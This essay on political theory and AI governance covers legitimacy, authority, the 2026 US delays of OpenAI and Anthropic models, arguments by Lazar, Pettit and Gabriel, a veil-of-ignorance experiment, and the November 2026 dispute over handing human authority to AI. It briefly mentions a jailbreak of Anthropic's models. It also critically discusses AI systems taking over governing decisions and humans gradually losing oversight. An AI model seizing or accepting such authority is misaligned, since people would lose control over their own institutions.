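# Political theorists and the governance of AI: who should be consulted, and who is

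## What political theorists study and who makes decisions about AI

Political theory is the study of how people ought to hold, share and justify power. It includes political philosophy, though some scholars distinguish the two. Political theorists have an obvious interest in AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements through which people decide how to build and use AI. The hardest of those decisions concern advanced AI, which here means the most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable successors that companies are trying to build. Whether decision-makers ought to consult political theorists is open to argument, and is separate from the factual question of whether they do.

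### A delayed release

In June 2026 two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to hold back its new model GPT-5.6. According to Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed, and announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that only a small group of trusted partners would have the model at first. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Government testers examined the model, and on 7 July OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July.

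Part of the disagreement was about facts. DW reported that US officials feared advanced models could find software flaws for foreign militaries and intelligence services to exploit. In its own tests, OpenAI had the model attack two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company conceded that no benchmark covers every way of using a model. More testing could reduce the uncertainty and show whether attackers can already get the same help from rival models, and perhaps how much a two-week delay helps people patching software.

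No test could show whether the government was entitled to ask. Someone also has to judge how much risk of an attack the public should bear so that defenders can have a better tool, and whether officials owe the company and its users an explanation. These are normative questions about what ought to be done or who has the right to decide, and facts alone do not settle them. Facts still matter, because people would have had little reason to argue about who could delay GPT-5.6 if it had been harmless.

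Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had gone further with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. On 12 June it ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the jailbreak demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Its second claim was normative. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process, which it said this order had not followed. Anthropic had money at stake in both claims, but either could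 be right even if the other was wrong. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Some questions that look factual also involve value judgements. Ten days before the Anthropic directive, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold at which a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model", based on a classified testing process. A model's test score is a fact, but to set the threshold, this intelligence official must also judge how much danger is worth preventing and what is worth giving up to prevent it.

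### Legitimacy and authority

Legitimacy is what entitles a holder of power to exercise it. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) frame the underlying question as why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do.

The word "legitimacy" has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates. In the descriptive sense, associated with the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. In the normative sense, power has to meet some standard of justification, whatever people believe. A poll in which most Americans approved of the GPT-5.6 delay would be good evidence of legitimacy in the first sense but would not settle whether the delay was legitimate in the second. Writers on AI use both senses. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026),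 for example, uses the descriptive sense in its complaint that private firms now set rules for speech and access outside the channels that the public recognises as conferring authority. Political theorists mostly mean the normative sense, and "legitimacy" without a qualifier has that meaning from here on.

Legitimacy also differs from getting the right result. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. Philip Pettit adds that a state can impose a just order improperly and so lack legitimacy. Even if delaying GPT-5.6 had prevented a serious attack, defenders of the delay would still have had to explain what entitled the White House to request it.

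Political authority is the right to rule, which means the right to issue directives and, on most accounts, to place others under a duty to follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts this with de facto authority, which a government has when people generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule. The entry also distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to do something. A doctor diagnosing a patient exercises theoretical authority, while a legislature setting a speed limit exercises practical authority. An adviser can have theoretical authority without any practical authority.

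The two companies' replies to Washington differ on this point. Anthropic obeyed an order that it thought mistaken, because the order was a legal directive. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent, since it comes from who gave the order and would hold even if the order were foolish. Fear of penalties would also explain Anthropic's obedience. OpenAI had received only a request, and said it cooperated because this was the strongest path to a wider release. When a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the official was right, the government had claimed no authority over the release. Political theorists study questions such as whether a request that a company hardly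 dares refuse differs much from an order.

### Political theory and its neighbours

In their introduction to *The Oxford Handbook of Political Theory*, Dryzek, Honig and Phillips (2006) describe a field with no dominant method, whose members share an interest in the demands of justice and the promise of democracy. They say that most work in the field has an irreducible normative component. Several other groups of scholars also study AI and power, and they would ask different questions about the same delay.

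| Field | What its members study | What they might ask about delaying a model |
|---|---|---|
| Political theory | How people ought to hold, share and justify power | By what right may officials in one country hold back a model that people everywhere want to use, and what do they owe those people? |
| Political science | How governments and other political institutions behave in practice | Do officials with a free hand over releases go easier on companies with friends in government? |
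| Moral philosophy | Right and wrong conduct in general, private as well as public | May a company sell a tool that will protect many people if it knows that some criminals will use it? |
| AI ethics | Moral problems in the design and use of AI | How many honest security researchers may a model turn away in order to stop one attacker? |
| Law | Which rules are in force and how courts apply them | Do the export-control statutes let the Commerce Department cut off a company's own foreign employees? |

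Political theory overlaps with law and moral philosophy. Lawyers can establish whether the Commerce Department had the legal power to act, and a political theorist may ask whether anyone should have such a power. Many legal scholars ask that too, and Dryzek and colleagues find the link between law and political theory strongest in constitutional law. Political theory is harder to separate from moral philosophy, but some theorists, who call themselves realists, deny that it is a branch of applied ethics. They argue that politics begins with people who disagree about morality and still have to live under common rules.

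AI ethics overlaps with all of these. The article *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limits the field to cases in which we do not readily know the right thing to do. This excludes theft with the help of AI, but includes the question of whether theft might be permissible in some special circumstance. By that definition, the question of who may delay a model also belongs to AI ethics. Scholars in the two fields seem to draw on each other's work less than they should. Henrik Skaug Sætra, endorsing Coeckelbergh's *The Political Philosophy of AI*, remarked that the two disciplines share many issues but that scholars rarely apply the history of political philosophy to AI. This is weak evidence, since it is one scholar's impression in an endorsement on a book's web page.

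### Who decides

Most decisions about advanced AI start inside companies, and many are settled there. For example, OpenAI's staff wrote the framework that defines a "critical" level of hacking ability, and OpenAI itself judged that GPT-5.6 fell short of that level. Company leaders decide who gets access to a model, what it costs, and which requests it will refuse. Their boards can usually overrule or dismiss them.

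Legislatures can limit this freedom by statute and leave agencies to apply the limits, as the European Union did with its AI Act. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model and ask for changes. In the United States, the executive has acted without a comparable statute. Trump's order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* places the order within a style of government that depends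 on broad executive discretion.

International bodies have far less power. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states and other groups meet to compare approaches. The United Nations states in its *FAQ* that the Dialogue does not regulate or enforce. Questions of legitimacy still arise at this level. An encyclopedia entry, *Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as the basic standard for judging every kind of governance, whether by a state, an international agency or a town council.

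Several of these institutions have advisory panels. The same General Assembly resolution set up a scientific panel of 40 members, who write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The members have independence because their findings don't need the United Nations' approval, but the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

The EU's Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts took up their posts in June 2026, can do more. A simple majority of its members can issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, after which the Commission can use its own powers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). A third of the members can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer, though the Office may refuse. A second EU body, the Advisory Forum, has members from industry, civil society and academia. Under Article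 67 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the Commission picks the forum's members, and the forum writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, another advisory body under the Act, requests them.

An advisory panel can therefore put findings on the record, draw attention to dangers, and make it awkward for officials to claim that nobody warned them. In the EU, it can also start a procedure. But it cannot compel anyone to act on its findings, so it has at most what philosophers call theoretical authority, which is authority about what to believe.

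A panel's mandate also limits which questions its members can answer together. The United Nations wants its panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. A political theorist on that panel could presumably help describe the ethical implications of AI, which fall within its remit, but a recommendation about who should control advanced AI would be hard to reconcile with the mandate.

### Presence, participation and influence

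This section distinguishes between presence, participation and influence, which a list of members tends to blur together. Presence means being a member or an employee of a body, participation means taking part in its drafting or deciding, and influence means changing what the body or its government decides.

Suppose a government sets up a council of twenty people to advise on delaying AI models, and appoints a political theorist called Okafor. Officials write the council's report before its first meeting. Members receive the text two days before publication, and Okafor sends no comments because she has exams to mark. Her name appears on the cover because she is present on the council, but she has not participated in its work or influenced its report.

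If Okafor had drafted a chapter proposing that companies and users have a right of appeal against a delay, she would have participated. She would have had influence only if her chapter led the minister to add that right to the bill. An outsider would struggle to establish this, since the minister may have planned to add it anyway. Okafor could also have influence without being present, for example if a civil servant remembered an argument from a book of hers read at university. Institutions usually publish their members' names, less often say who drafted what, and almost never record what they would have done without a given adviser.

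### Who counts as a political theorist

Whether political theorists are among those who make decisions about AI depends partly on who counts as one. Under the narrow definition, a political theorist is someone whose post, doctorate or main publications are in political theory or political philosophy. The broad definition adds other philosophers and legal scholars who work mainly on what political institutions ought to do.

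Job titles don't reliably identify political theorists because they work in several different departments. Dryzek and colleagues find them in political science, philosophy and law, with a few in history, sociology and economics. Bagg jokes in *The Future of Political Theory* that theorists look like impostors everywhere, because social scientists take them for colleagues who are bad at mathematics and philosophers take them for colleagues who are bad at logic.

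Some of this goes back to a quarrel within American political science. Dryzek and colleagues recall that from the 1950s, scholars who wanted a more scientific discipline tried to purge the theorists, and partly succeeded in one or two large departments. *Political Theory within and without Political Science* (2025) draws on archives to argue that the theorists played a larger part in the split. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, leading theorists such as Leo Strauss and Sheldon Wolin defined their work as humanistic and opposed to their colleagues' methods. As a result, the word "theory" became ambiguous, since some political scientists use it for mathematical models that explain how people behave. A specialist in those models meets neither rule unless they also work on how institutions ought to behave.

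Okafor's council shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose its other members include a philosopher of technology who writes mainly about how regulators should govern algorithms, a constitutional lawyer who writes mainly about making agencies answerable, and a medical ethicist who studies patients' consent to AI diagnosis. The remaining sixteen are engineers, economists and executives. Under the narrow rule, one of the twenty members is a political theorist, or 5 percent. Under the broad rule, three are, or 15 percent. The ethicist doesn't count under either rule.

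The narrow rule leaves out people who do the same work under another title, yet it includes a company's policy manager who wrote a doctorate on Thomas Hobbes and has not worked on the subject since. The broad rule requires a judgement about what somebody "mainly" works on, and two careful readers of the same list of publications could disagree. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology who has written a book on political philosophy, could be counted or left out under either rule. A fair count gives both figures, because a critic who wanted to show that governments ignore political theory would choose the narrow rule and an official defending a panel's record would choose the broad one.

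## What political theory says about who should control advanced AI

Whether it matters who counts as a political theorist depends on what political theorists contribute. They mostly contribute arguments, which anyone can check premise by premise. Several have argued about who should control advanced AI. Each of their arguments has at least one premise that a reasonable person could reject, and finding that premise is often the most useful part of checking the argument.

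### Permission to build it

Most public debate about AI concerns the rules that companies should follow while they build it. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, start a step earlier. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

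1. In a democracy the people are sovereign, so they should decide together, at least through representatives, on anything that would transform their common life.
2. AGI could transform it more than any earlier invention.
3. Building AGI is a choice, and people could decide against it.
4. At present a few people at a few companies are making that choice, and no company board can represent everyone it affects.
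5. So the companies need the public's permission, and safety rules are no substitute for it.

In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar puts the conclusion to the companies as a question: on what basis do they consider themselves democratically authorised?

They could reply by disputing the claim about what the people must decide together. Democracies have rarely voted on a technology before its inventors built it, and nobody held a referendum on the internet or the smartphone. A country whose inventors needed a majority's permission would be less free and probably poorer. On this view, voters have already authorised the companies by electing legislatures that could stop them and choose not to.

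Lazar and Pascal can answer that legislatures can normally regulate a technology after seeing what it does, but may not get that chance with AGI. *AGI and Democracy*, the version of their essay published by Harvard's Ash Center, warns that people could come to defer to AGI irreversibly. If that is the concern, the premise should be narrowed to say that the public must give permission in advance only for technologies it could not later reverse, however large or small the change. That would exempt the smartphone and most of today's AI products. It would also make the conclusion depend on a forecast, and political theorists have no special skill at forecasting technology.

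The claim that AGI is a choice also needs qualifying. Lazar and Pascal point to human cloning, which people have managed to slow or stop. But no government expected human cloning to bring it a military or economic advantage. If one country gave up AGI alone, another might still build it, so the choice may only be open to several countries acting together.

Some companies already ask the public how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but deny that democratic input amounts to democratic control, because whoever invites the input also decides which questions to ask. Suppose a company brings together a thousand people to decide how its chatbot should talk about abortion, and follows their advice exactly. They have had real influence on that one matter, but no say in whether the company should train a larger model, or on what data, and the company could have ignored any opinion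 they volunteered on those questions. Lazar and Pascal expect the public and the investors to disagree about many such decisions. They also expect investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company to get their way, whatever its legal structure.

Their remedy is closer democratic oversight and a "public option", a publicly funded developer working alongside the private ones. They think this would take about ten times the commitment behind the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power. But public money would not guarantee public control. Officials of an elected government made Anthropic cut off its foreign users in June 2026, yet Anthropic still had grounds to complain about how they did it.

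### Power that produces good results

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) explains why it would not be enough for a company to build such a system and for the system to behave well. Lazar defines power over someone as the ability to affect their interests, options, or beliefs and desires. This power grows with how much the holder can do to a person, how much of that person's life it covers, and how many people are subject to it. AI can increase all three. For example, a lender that once had to send debt collectors can now disable a borrower's car automatically after a missed payment.

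According to Lazar, power of this kind raises three objections even when its holder means well. The people subject to it are less free, they are no longer the holder's equals, and they no longer shape the terms of their common life. Good results may outweigh these objections but cannot remove them. Removing them requires the holder to use the power for the right ends and in the right way, which includes treating like cases alike, giving explanations and allowing appeals. The holder must also be the right person to have the power. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates this last requirement with a bail hearing. Magistrate Smith is entitled to set a defendant's bail conditions and Joe is not, even if Joe is wiser, because Joe isn't a magistrate.

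Lazar gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would trace the contacts of infected people, but the apps only worked properly with a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance. He objects that the companies made the choice for everyone, when it belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

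He then applies the same standards to "aligned" AI, meaning AI that reliably acts on the values people want it to have:

1. An AI system exercises power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control.
2. Future systems may fit that description, if people rely on them to run large parts of life.
3. Good ends alone do not fully justify power. Its holder must also use it properly and be entitled to it.
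4. An AI system is extremely unlikely to meet those two further standards, because nobody fully understands how such systems work and because people ruled by one would not be ruling themselves.
5. So people should prevent the deployment of AI with governing power, even if it is aligned.

The claim that AI could hardly ever be entitled to power is the weak point. A parliament could vote, after long debate and with broad public support, to let an AI system set interest rates for a fixed term of five years. Parliaments already give this job to central bankers, whose models few voters could follow, and it isn't obvious why voters couldn't authorise an AI system in the same way. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which borrows Lazar's definition of an automatic authority, calls the shift towards governing through such systems inevitable and potentially desirable.

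Lazar could reply that a banker has to give reasons and can lose her job for persistent misconduct. An AI system could also give reasons, but people might be unable to tell whether those reasons had anything to do with its decision. That is a good argument for caution, though it would be weaker if researchers could interpret the systems better. The interest-rate case therefore seems to defeat the argument for banning AI from all public power. It doesn't justify giving AI power without limits or an end date, since a people who cannot take power back have stopped governing themselves.

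### A benevolent company

Some political theorists argue for non-domination, which means not being subject to another's power to interfere with you at will, even if they never use it. Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of this view, which philosophers call republican after the Roman republic, not the American party. Its standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave is still dominated because the master could interfere at any time.

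Suppose a company called Halden supplies the AI system that a small country uses to run its hospitals, banks and schools. Halden's founder can change what the system does, or switch it off, with one message to her engineers. The country would need two years to switch suppliers. She is a decent woman who has never used this power and hopes she never will.

If freedom is the absence of interference, the people of this country have lost none of it. A republican would disagree, because on the republican view people are unfree when somebody can interfere with their choices at will. Halden's founder has that power, even though she is kind and permits them to live as they please.

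Critics deny that the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree. Lazar cites Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who argue that freedom depends on the risk of interference. Suppose the chance that Halden's founder will interfere in a given year is 1 in 10,000. A second supplier is subject to courts and contracts, but its managers are careless about both, so the chance is 1 in 20, or 500 times as high. A republican who looked only at what each supplier could do at will would have to say that the country is freer with the second, which is hard to believe.

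Republicans can reply that people accommodate the founder without being asked. The finance minister thinks twice before taxing Halden, and a newspaper editor drops a story about the founder's brother, though she asked for neither favour and may never hear of them. Republicans can also point out that she may die, sell the company or change her mind. Lazar gives the example of Twitter, where a change of ownership in 2022 showed how easily the intentions behind a platform can change. This second reply is weaker because it shows only that the long-run risk is higher than it looks, which Carter and Kramer can accept.

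Someone could think these people are perfectly free and still admit that they are not the founder's equals. This inequality is Lazar's second objection to power, and it applies regardless of how likely the founder is to use her power. It may better explain what is wrong at Halden.

The dispute matters less for policy than it may seem, because advance notice of changes, a court that can block them and a quick way to switch suppliers would reduce both the risk and the domination. The two views disagree when a company with a spotless record asks people to trust it. Someone who cares only about risk may reasonably agree to do so, but a republican will still want the court, and will want it just as much if the government takes over Halden and gives the off switch to a president who can use it at will.

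### Principles for people who disagree

Whoever controls an AI system also has some control over the values that it acts on. Iason Gabriel, a political theorist who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that developers should not go looking for the true morality and then build it in. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues in steps that he takes largely from John Rawls:

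1. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and evidence and argument alone will not bring them to agree.
2. So developers who built a single moral doctrine into powerful AI would be imposing it on people who reject it, even if the doctrine were true.
3. Nobody should impose values on others in this way, which could amount to domination.
4. So developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair while they go on disagreeing about the rest.

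But fairness is a value too. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. A man who believes that clerics should rule, or that wives should obey their husbands, does not share it, and a procedure that gives everyone an equal say imposes equality on him. Gabriel partly concedes this when he says that some practices are so oppressive that developers may need to build in constraints against them even where most people approve. The ban on imposing values therefore has exceptions. A more modest rule would be that developers should impose no more than people need in order to live together as equals. Such a rule would still stop a company from training its models on the founder's preferred moral theory.

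Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles and has doubts about each. One is to look for values people already share, such as human rights, which different traditions support for different reasons. Rights against violence have wide support but give an AI system little guidance in situations that don't involve violence. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Written codes of AI ethics are another possible source of agreement, and Gabriel cites a review of 84 of them by Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the codes differed on what these words meant, companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

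Another method is to add up people's views, by voting or by some other rule. The difficulty here is partly mathematical. Suppose three people rank what an AI system should do when someone makes a risky request:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Refuse | Warn | Comply |
| Ben | Warn | Comply | Refuse |
| Cal | Comply | Refuse | Warn |

Ann and Cal prefer refusing to warning, Ann and Ben prefer warning to complying, and Ben and Cal prefer complying to refusing. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the group votes on the options in pairs, whoever sets the order can choose the winner. For example, if the group first votes between refusing and warning, warning is eliminated, and complying then beats refusing. The Marquis de Condorcet found this problem in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that with three or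 more options, every rule for combining people's rankings breaks at least one of a few conditions that look mild.

This gives some mathematical support to Lazar and Pascal's point about agendas, because a company could let the public vote on everything and still get its way by choosing the order of the votes. There is still a case for voting. Gabriel argues that a vote can give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them. He discusses a proposal in which people vote only on an AI system's "constitution", meaning its basic goals and limits, and delegate the detailed rules.

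Gabriel's remaining method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Since they can't favour themselves, the result should be fair. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want safe AI and, more tentatively, some human control over it. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off most. Not everyone agrees that Rawls's theory applies to AI. Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether that includes private companies or only institutions that can legally coerce people.

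### An experiment with the veil

Researchers can try out the veil of ignorance on people, which is unusual for a device of political philosophy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, did this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were computer bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Some of the four fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping players who already had good fields. Some participants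 chose behind the veil, before they learned which field was theirs, while a control group chose afterwards.

The results below are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were twice as high behind the veil as in the control group.

| Study | Recruited | What was distinctive | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
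| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat, with the plan registered in advance | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with avatars, also registered in advance | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

The two large studies deserve the most weight, and they suggest that the veil roughly doubled the odds or a little more. The ninefold figure comes from a small sample and has a very wide interval.

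Rawls also predicted that people would stand by their choice after the veil lifted. To test this, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again for a further, hypothetical round. The test is most informative for people whose new field gave them a selfish reason to switch. Among such people in study 2 who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66 percent stood by that choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30 percent in the control group. Among those who had first chosen the biggest harvest, the figures were 29 and 33 percent. Studies 1 and 3 also found that people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to stick to their choice, but studies 4 and 5 did not. Because the extra round was hypothetical, participants presumably gave up little by being generous in it.

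In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. This is evidence against the view of some economists that people behind the veil help the worst-off only because they are afraid of being among them. But participants explained their choices after making them, and fairness is a natural reason to give for having helped the disadvantaged.

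The failure in study 5 matters more than the study's size suggests, because study 1 found a large effect with about as many people. Participants in study 5 could see from charts how each principle would share out the trees, but they had no description that mentioned the "most disadvantaged" players. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people reason morally about principles only when the principles are put into words. A less favourable reading is that the wording nudged people towards the kinder answer.

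Participants also had only two principles to choose from. In earlier experiments, many people preferred a mixture that guaranteed everyone a minimum and made the total above it as large as possible, but this experiment did not offer that option. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the veil makes people less selfish in a simple sharing problem, but it offers no direct evidence about who should control AI. Weidinger and colleagues themselves say that data can inform a normative debate but cannot conclusively settle it.

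### Sharing power, and how far ahead to look

The arguments so far are mostly about what to prevent. Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, and her co-authors think this is too narrow. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, they criticize the dominant approaches to AI governance as reactive, punitive and aimed at defending the status quo. They propose replacing these approaches with one based on "power-sharing liberalism", a theory Allen set out in *Justice by Means of Democracy*. Many liberals treat free speech and private property as basic, and regard the right to take part in government mainly as a way of protecting them. Allen holds that the right to take part is just as basic, and that prosperity cannot make up for losing it.

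The roadmap argues that governments should use technology policy to advance human flourishing, and that people can flourish only with a stable democracy and some economic power of their own. It concludes that AI policy should include large public investments in public goods, personnel and democracy, as well as rules against particular harms.

When GPT-5.6 was delayed, officials concentrated on one danger, that attackers would use the model to find software flaws. Allen and her co-authors could accept the delay and still say that it dealt with a small part of the problem. They would presumably also want governments to employ more people who can assess such models, to support AI projects that serve the public, and to give citizens more say over both. These measures have something in common with Lazar and Pascal's public option. They are also expensive and would do little about a dangerous model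 due for release next month.

Gabriel's argument suggests an objection to the first step. People disagree about what it means to flourish, so a government that promotes flourishing through AI could end up promoting one group's idea of it. A monk and a venture capitalist, for example, may have entirely different ideas. Allen's best defence is that her policies aim at the conditions for flourishing rather than any particular version of it. The monk and the venture capitalist both benefit from stable government and a secure income, even if they want different amounts of income.

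Allen's programme would take decades, and some theorists look even further ahead. Much of *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), by Mathias Risse, a philosopher at the Harvard Kennedy School, concerns problems that people already have, such as surveillance and the ownership of data. But in the last part Risse asks what moral status and political membership artificial minds might have in what the physicist Max Tegmark calls "Life 3.0", in which intelligent beings can redesign their own bodies as well as their minds. One reason to look so far ahead is that constitutions and moral ideas change slowly, while AI may change quickly. The risk is that theorists could spend years on a future that never comes and neglect people whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly cut off.

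Events have strengthened Risse's side. When Lazar wrote *Automatic Authorities*, people could still reasonably wonder whether language models would ever be reliable enough for high-stakes work. By November 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly arguing about whether people should hand decisions over to AI far more intelligent than humans.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

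On 25 November, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told an interviewer that people will want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI. A 2024 essay of his described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Mills included an opposing remark as well, that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

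Rival executives had already spoken out against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Altman had also said that if curing cancer means losing all agency and control, that is a terrible sales pitch, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Five days after the Axios report, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

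Amodei called the Axios account absurd, but Axios stood by its report. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", in a post reproduced in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He argued that autocrats have always promised better and faster decisions, and that the case against them applies word for word to government by AI. He treated automating particular tasks as a separate matter and had mixed views on it. He thought that letting AI drive cars or design cancer drugs could save many lives, but that letting it build its own successors might need limits. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

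The three executives say nearly the same thing about who should govern. All three have a commercial interest in sounding reassuring, so their statements are only moderate evidence of what they believe.

According to Mills, some people at Anthropic accept the argument for handing control to AI. They argue that AI will at some point be demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters and curing diseases, and that decisions should go to whoever makes them best. They conclude that it would be irrational, or even unethical, for people to keep control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the cars are safer than human drivers.

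The comparison shows what is wrong with the idea that decisions should go to whoever makes them best. A car's safety record is a good reason to let it drive, but not to let it decide where you go or whether you should have stayed at home with your children. No track record can settle questions like these, because people disagree about what counts as success. Even where they agree, Lazar's third standard still applies, and being good at something does not entitle anyone to do it to other people. Lazar is a little less strict than Amodei, since he allows that enough good might override the objections to illegitimate power, whereas Amodei wrote "never". Lazar's version is easier to defend in a case like a plague that would kill millions.

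Much of the quarrel came from confusing delegating a task with giving up authority. People who delegate a task hand over the work but keep the power to set its goals and limits, judge how well it is going and take it back. They give up authority if they let someone else choose the goals or lose the ability to take the work back. A hospital that lets AI set drug doses, checks the results and could return to human doctors next week has delegated a task. If Amodei had something like that in mind in February, the remark is consistent with his reply. The economy in his 2024 essay is a harder case, because AI systems that decide what to reward in people are choosing goals. He presented it only as a possibility and said that the distribution could be derived from human values. That might satisfy someone who cares only about good ends, but it leaves open who would have authorised the arrangement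 or could end it. In his November post, he defended an old remark about autonomous weapons that Mills had quoted, but did not discuss this passage or the life-critical remark.

A society can also give up authority without deciding to. A benefits office, for example, might use AI to check claims against rules passed by parliament. The system does well, so the office asks it to draft clearer rules, and after a few years ministers approve the drafts unread. Later the office asks it how to divide the budget between pensioners and children. By then the officials who understood the rules have retired. Parliament still has the legal power to take everything back, but none of the remaining officials could do the work. Lazar and Pascal describe this danger as an absent-minded walk down a primrose path. They also argue, based on decades of research on automation, that people who merely supervise a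 machine reliably fail to step in when it matters. If they are right, the legal power to take back control is not enough, and institutions would have to practise using it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that much of the industry expects an outcome like this. He was writing in a personal capacity in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in the lecture that people in the industry share this expectation because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good. Lazar and Pascal deny that inevitability when they call AGI a choice. If enough powerful people think a handover is inevitable, they may stop trying to prevent it and so help to bring it about.

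The executives' slogans don't specify which humans should be in control. If Halden's founder commanded a superintelligent system that did whatever she wanted, a human would control it, but everyone else would be at her mercy. This objection also applies to OpenAI's statement of 30 November, which says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI also proposes basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggests what developers should have to show before they pass the first limit. Society would be answering a question that a company had already framed. In his post, Amodei wrote that society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each make some of the decisions about automation, but he didn't say who should determine which decisions each group makes.

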